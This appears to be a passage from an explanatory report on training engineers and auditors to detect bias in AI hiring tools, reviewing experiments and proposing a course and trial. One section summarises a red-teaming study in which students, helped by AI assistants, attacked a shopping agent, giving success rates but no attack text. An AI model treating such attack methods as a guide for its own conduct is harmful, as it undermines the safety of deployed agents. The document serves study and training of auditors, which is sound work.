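Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues assigned the paper at random, but the people who understood it may have been better engineers to begin with, which weakens the evidence that the paper helped them.

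An engineer could easily misapply such advice. A common correction is to give more weight to records from under-represented groups. If women make up half of future applicants but only 10% of the training records, the engineer can count each woman's record nine times, which gives women and men equal weight. This works if the women in the data are typical of female applicants. If they are mostly women who are weak at maths, the extra weight reinforces a false link between being a woman and being weak at maths. The engineer has to ask how the data was collected before choosing a correction, and a short paper gives no practice in that.

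The experiment also tested whether some engineers were less biased than others. It found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms, though only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. But errors tended to be more alike between two men than between a man and a woman, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. These findings support using mixed-gender teams rather than relying on female engineers to prevent bias.

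Cowgill and colleagues' workshop summary reports the direction of the effects of the reminder and the guidance but not their size, so an employer can't use it to estimate how much improvement to expect. The experiment also didn't test a course. Its guidance was written, like the guide that helped participants so little in the Farsight study.

### Awareness without skills

Experiments like this are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are therefore much better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what would help them.

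Studies of developers and other practitioners show some progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by accident. More recent studies describe regular procedures, and one found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn to use the software. Another study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice is useful because most comparisons over time involve different people, and those interested in the subject are probably more likely to agree to an interview.

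Awareness of AI's potential harms has grown faster than the skills needed to test for them. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often lack the training, expertise and organisational support to test and audit AI systems well. Even in fields with anti-discrimination laws, such as finance and human resources, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

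Companies increasingly use fairness toolkits, software that calculates measures such as selection rates for each group. A toolkit saves work, but its user still has to choose the right comparison. If an engineer enters the pooled records from the engineering and support example, the toolkit will correctly calculate an impact ratio of 1.01. The engineer may then conclude that the tool being tested treats the groups equally, though group B does much worse in both jobs. The review found that practitioners also repeatedly misinterpreted or mistrusted the output of tools that explain a model's predictions, and that toolkits and guidelines often fit poorly with the particular products people were building. A trainer can address some of this by having engineers use the toolkit on their own product and explain what each number leaves out.

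The review covers papers up to August 2025. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and the review's findings about what practitioners know mainly reflect American and European companies.

### Learning from worked examples

Worked examples are a natural alternative to written advice because they show a beginner what a finding looks like. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that gives such examples to people auditing an image generator. Each example includes the prompts, the resulting images, a short explanation of whom they could harm, and a request to think of something similar that could affect the user or people they care about. One example compares a politician giving a speech with a politician's secretary giving one.

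After a ten-minute introduction, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes looking for harmful images and submitted 164 reports. Students who viewed more examples submitted more reports per prompt, with a correlation of 0.769, which is very strong for a study of human behaviour. Several students said they wouldn't have known where to start without the examples.

But the students chose how many examples to view, and keen students may both read more examples and write more reports. Measuring reports per prompt could also create part of the correlation. Suppose two students each submit four reports, but one spends half the session reading examples and tries 10 prompts, while the other reads none and tries 20. The first student has twice as many reports per prompt, without having found anything more. To measure the effect of the examples, researchers would have to randomly assign how many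 each student sees and compare the total number of different harms found.

Students in this study who read many examples often submitted close variations on them. One viewed a comparison of "professional hairstyles" and "unprofessional hairstyles" and then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Copying is a reasonable way to begin, but an auditor who only copies will mostly find harms that the trainer already knows about. About 69% of the tags that students used to describe affected groups concerned race or gender, and disability received much less attention. To counter this, the system showed students which topics others had neglected. Twelve students said this had nudged them towards less explored topics, but a large gap remained.

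Comparing two sets of images seems to have been a more dependable habit. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved such a comparison. The software encouraged comparisons, so this figure doesn't prove that they help, but a trainer could easily teach the habit and test whether it does.

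### Learning with an AI assistant

A language model can also supply examples tailored to the system under test. In a study by Park and colleagues, 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, tested a shopping agent for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without it. One assistant suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. This help raised the students' average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. About half had the help first, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

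The benefit was uneven across students, which the average does not show. Thirty did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successful attack with or without it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement was real, because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and when they had help, they saw an AI's assessment first. They rated 43% of the replies as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% when working alone. They may have provoked worse replies, or the AI's assessments may have led them to overrate the severity of ordinary ones. Ratings by experts who didn't know which condition each reply came from could have separated the two explanations, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

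Some figures suggest that students stopped thinking for themselves. When the assistant flagged a failure, students recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But while the assistant flagged 275 of 310 exchanges as failures, students counted only 51 as successful attacks. They seem to have accepted its failure categories much more readily than its judgment that an exchange was a failure, though they may also have counted an attack as successful only if it caused the failure they were aiming for.

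Students in the study may have learned something from the AI assistant. In the session with AI help, the attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the session without it. Some said the suggestions taught them how to construct an attack, though six said they got stuck on the kinds of attack the assistant proposed. The assistant's influence on the students' verdicts could also explain some of the gap. A better test of learning would compare people who had used the assistant with people who had not, with both groups working without it.

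The professionals whom Park and colleagues interviewed afterwards expected their work to change. One said the job was now to manage red-teaming agents rather than to be a red-teamer. Someone managing these agents needs to know when one is missing something. In this study, the assistants and the shopping agent all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they could easily have shared blind spots.

AI seems to be less helpful for deciding what to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on the abilities of public models, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology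 Review. That doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful, and METR's researchers have high standards. A model may still be able to write 500 pairs of CVs once somebody has decided that names are worth testing. For now, training time is probably better spent on choosing questions and checking answers than on producing test cases by hand.

### A course built around practice

Suppose an employer wants to train the engineers and auditors who work on its CV-screening tool. The evidence so far suggests a course in which people spend most of their time testing systems whose faults the trainer already knows, so that they can find out what they missed. It might take five half-days:

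1. **Data.** Participants receive biased hiring records and work out who is missing and why. They then try a correction and check it against representative records that the trainer has held back. They also draft a request for better data, since that may help more than any correction.
2. **Comparison.** They run paired tests on a tool that penalises career breaks. Swapping names reveals nothing, so they have to think of another comparison.
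3. **Examples.** They audit a chatbot without any examples, then study a varied set, then audit a different kind of system. The change of system makes it harder to succeed by copying.
4. **AI assistance.** They write down their own verdict on each reply before seeing the assistant's. The trainer has made some of the assistant's verdicts wrong, and participants estimate how often it errs.
5. **A full audit.** They examine several versions of the screening tool, including some with no planted fault, and write a report that says who should act on it.

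Writing down a verdict first adds only a few seconds per reply, but it leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them. If the two verdicts differ, the person has to look again. This would not prevent every mistake, since someone tired or rushed can write down anything.

Managers need some of the training too. If an engineer learns to recognise unrepresentative data but has no authority to delay a launch or buy better records, the course may only frustrate them more. Managers could spend an hour learning how a fault harms applicants and agreeing who can stop a release, which could help more than a sixth half-day for engineers.

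Parts of this proposal could fail. Practising on planted faults might teach people to look for the kinds of fault that trainers tend to plant. Five half-days is also a lot of time to ask of a small company, so it matters whether the course works better than something that takes less time.

### Testing whether the course works

To find out whether being taught by a trainer helps, an employer or group of employers could randomly assign people to take the course now or in a year. Those waiting would meanwhile get the same reading material and hours of practice, but without a trainer. If they did equally well, the employer could save the cost of the teaching.

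Assigning whole teams would be safer than assigning individuals, because people on the course might otherwise pass its lessons to teammates in the comparison group, which would hide some of its effect. Cowgill and colleagues similarly worried about students sharing homework and adapted their design to deal with it.

Afterwards, everyone would audit versions of a screening tool, some with a planted fault and some without. The faults should differ from those in the course. Some should be real faults from earlier versions, such as the extractor that dropped half of a two-column CV, because planted faults can be easier to find than real ones.

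Counting only the faults people find would reward suspicion. The table compares untrained auditors with two imaginary courses, and assumes that one in five real tools has a serious fault:

| | Untrained | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tools correctly flagged | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Sound tools wrongly flagged | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Faulty tools found, per 100 audits | 10 | 14 | 14 |
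| False alarms, per 100 audits | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 56% | 30% | 64% |

Both courses help people find more faults, but graduates of course A mostly raise false alarms. Their colleagues would waste time investigating and might start to ignore them. Course A could still be worthwhile if a missed fault would do terrible damage and checking an alarm took only ten minutes. The trial should report the rates of detected faults and false alarms so that employers can decide.

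The trial would have to be fairly large. If each person audited one faulty tool, it would take about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. Assigning whole teams increases the number, because teammates tend to perform alike:

people needed = people needed with individual assignment × (1 + (team size − 1) × similarity within teams)

Similarity runs from 0, if teammates are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they all get the same result. With teams of four and a similarity of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the trial would need about 149 people per group, or about 300 in total. Having each person audit several tools would reduce the number of people needed. One company probably couldn't spare that many engineers, but several could run the trial together.

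Participants should also build something, because finding faults is only part of the work. They could all get the same biased records and the same eight hours to write a screening model, which the researchers would then test on representative data. The researchers should report bias separately from overall accuracy, or a course that works like the reminder could look like a success. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar format, in which participants worked on one fixed programming task for up to eight hours, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older model reached in eight. The pilot compared AI models rather than training, but it shows how a fixed task makes people's results directly comparable.

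AI assistants complicate the test because most participants will use them at work. The researchers could give half of each group an assistant during the test. Comparing the four combinations would show whether training still helps people who have AI, and whether AI helps trained people more or less than untrained ones. A course might help people working alone a great deal but barely help those with a good assistant. The results could change within months as the assistants improve, so the researchers should record which versions people used.

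### Checking real projects later

A good test result would not show that people use what they learned, so outside auditors could follow up about six months later. They would examine a random sample of real projects from people who had taken the course and people who had not, without knowing which were which. The auditors would look for faults the teams had missed and check whether the teams had fixed the faults they did find.

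The outside auditors should spend the same effort on every project. Counting the problems that teams report in their own systems would be misleading. A trained team may report more problems only because it looks harder, and a team that reports none may have built a good system or never tested it.

Researchers should follow up everyone they assigned to a group, including people who skipped the course. In the sticky-stories study, most people never answered the follow-up email. Outside audits avoid that problem as long as the employers agree to them before the trial starts. Because real applicants could be losing interviews, the auditors would have to report any serious fault to the team at once, even if this made later comparisons less clear.

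Researchers testing the course should publish their main outcomes before the trial begins. The Cowgill trial was registered on May 20, 2019, 17 days after its listed start, with predictive accuracy as the main outcome. But accuracy can improve while most of the bias remains, as it did with the reminder. The main outcomes for the course trial should be the share of faults found, the share of false alarms and the bias of the finished models. The researchers should also set out how they will judge the six-month audits.

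### What a credential certifies

An employer can't give an outside auditor a trial before hiring them, and may look for a credential instead. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and must pass a multiple-choice exam. New York City's law on hiring tools does not require a credential, only that the auditor be independent.

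A multiple-choice exam can usefully show employers that someone knows what an impact ratio is, but it shows less about whether they would think to calculate the ratio separately for each job without being prompted. In the Cowgill experiment, most of the engineers who received technical guidance did not use it. No one appears to have tested whether auditors with a credential find more faults than auditors without one.

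A certifying body could add a practical exam in which candidates spend a day examining several systems, some faulty and some sound, and lose marks for both false alarms and missed faults. Each sitting would need new faults, because candidates would soon share the old ones. This exam would cost more to run than a multiple-choice one. To find out whether the extra cost was justified, the body could have independent auditors re-examine a sample of systems that its candidates had later audited at work, then check which exam better predicted who had missed the fewest faults.
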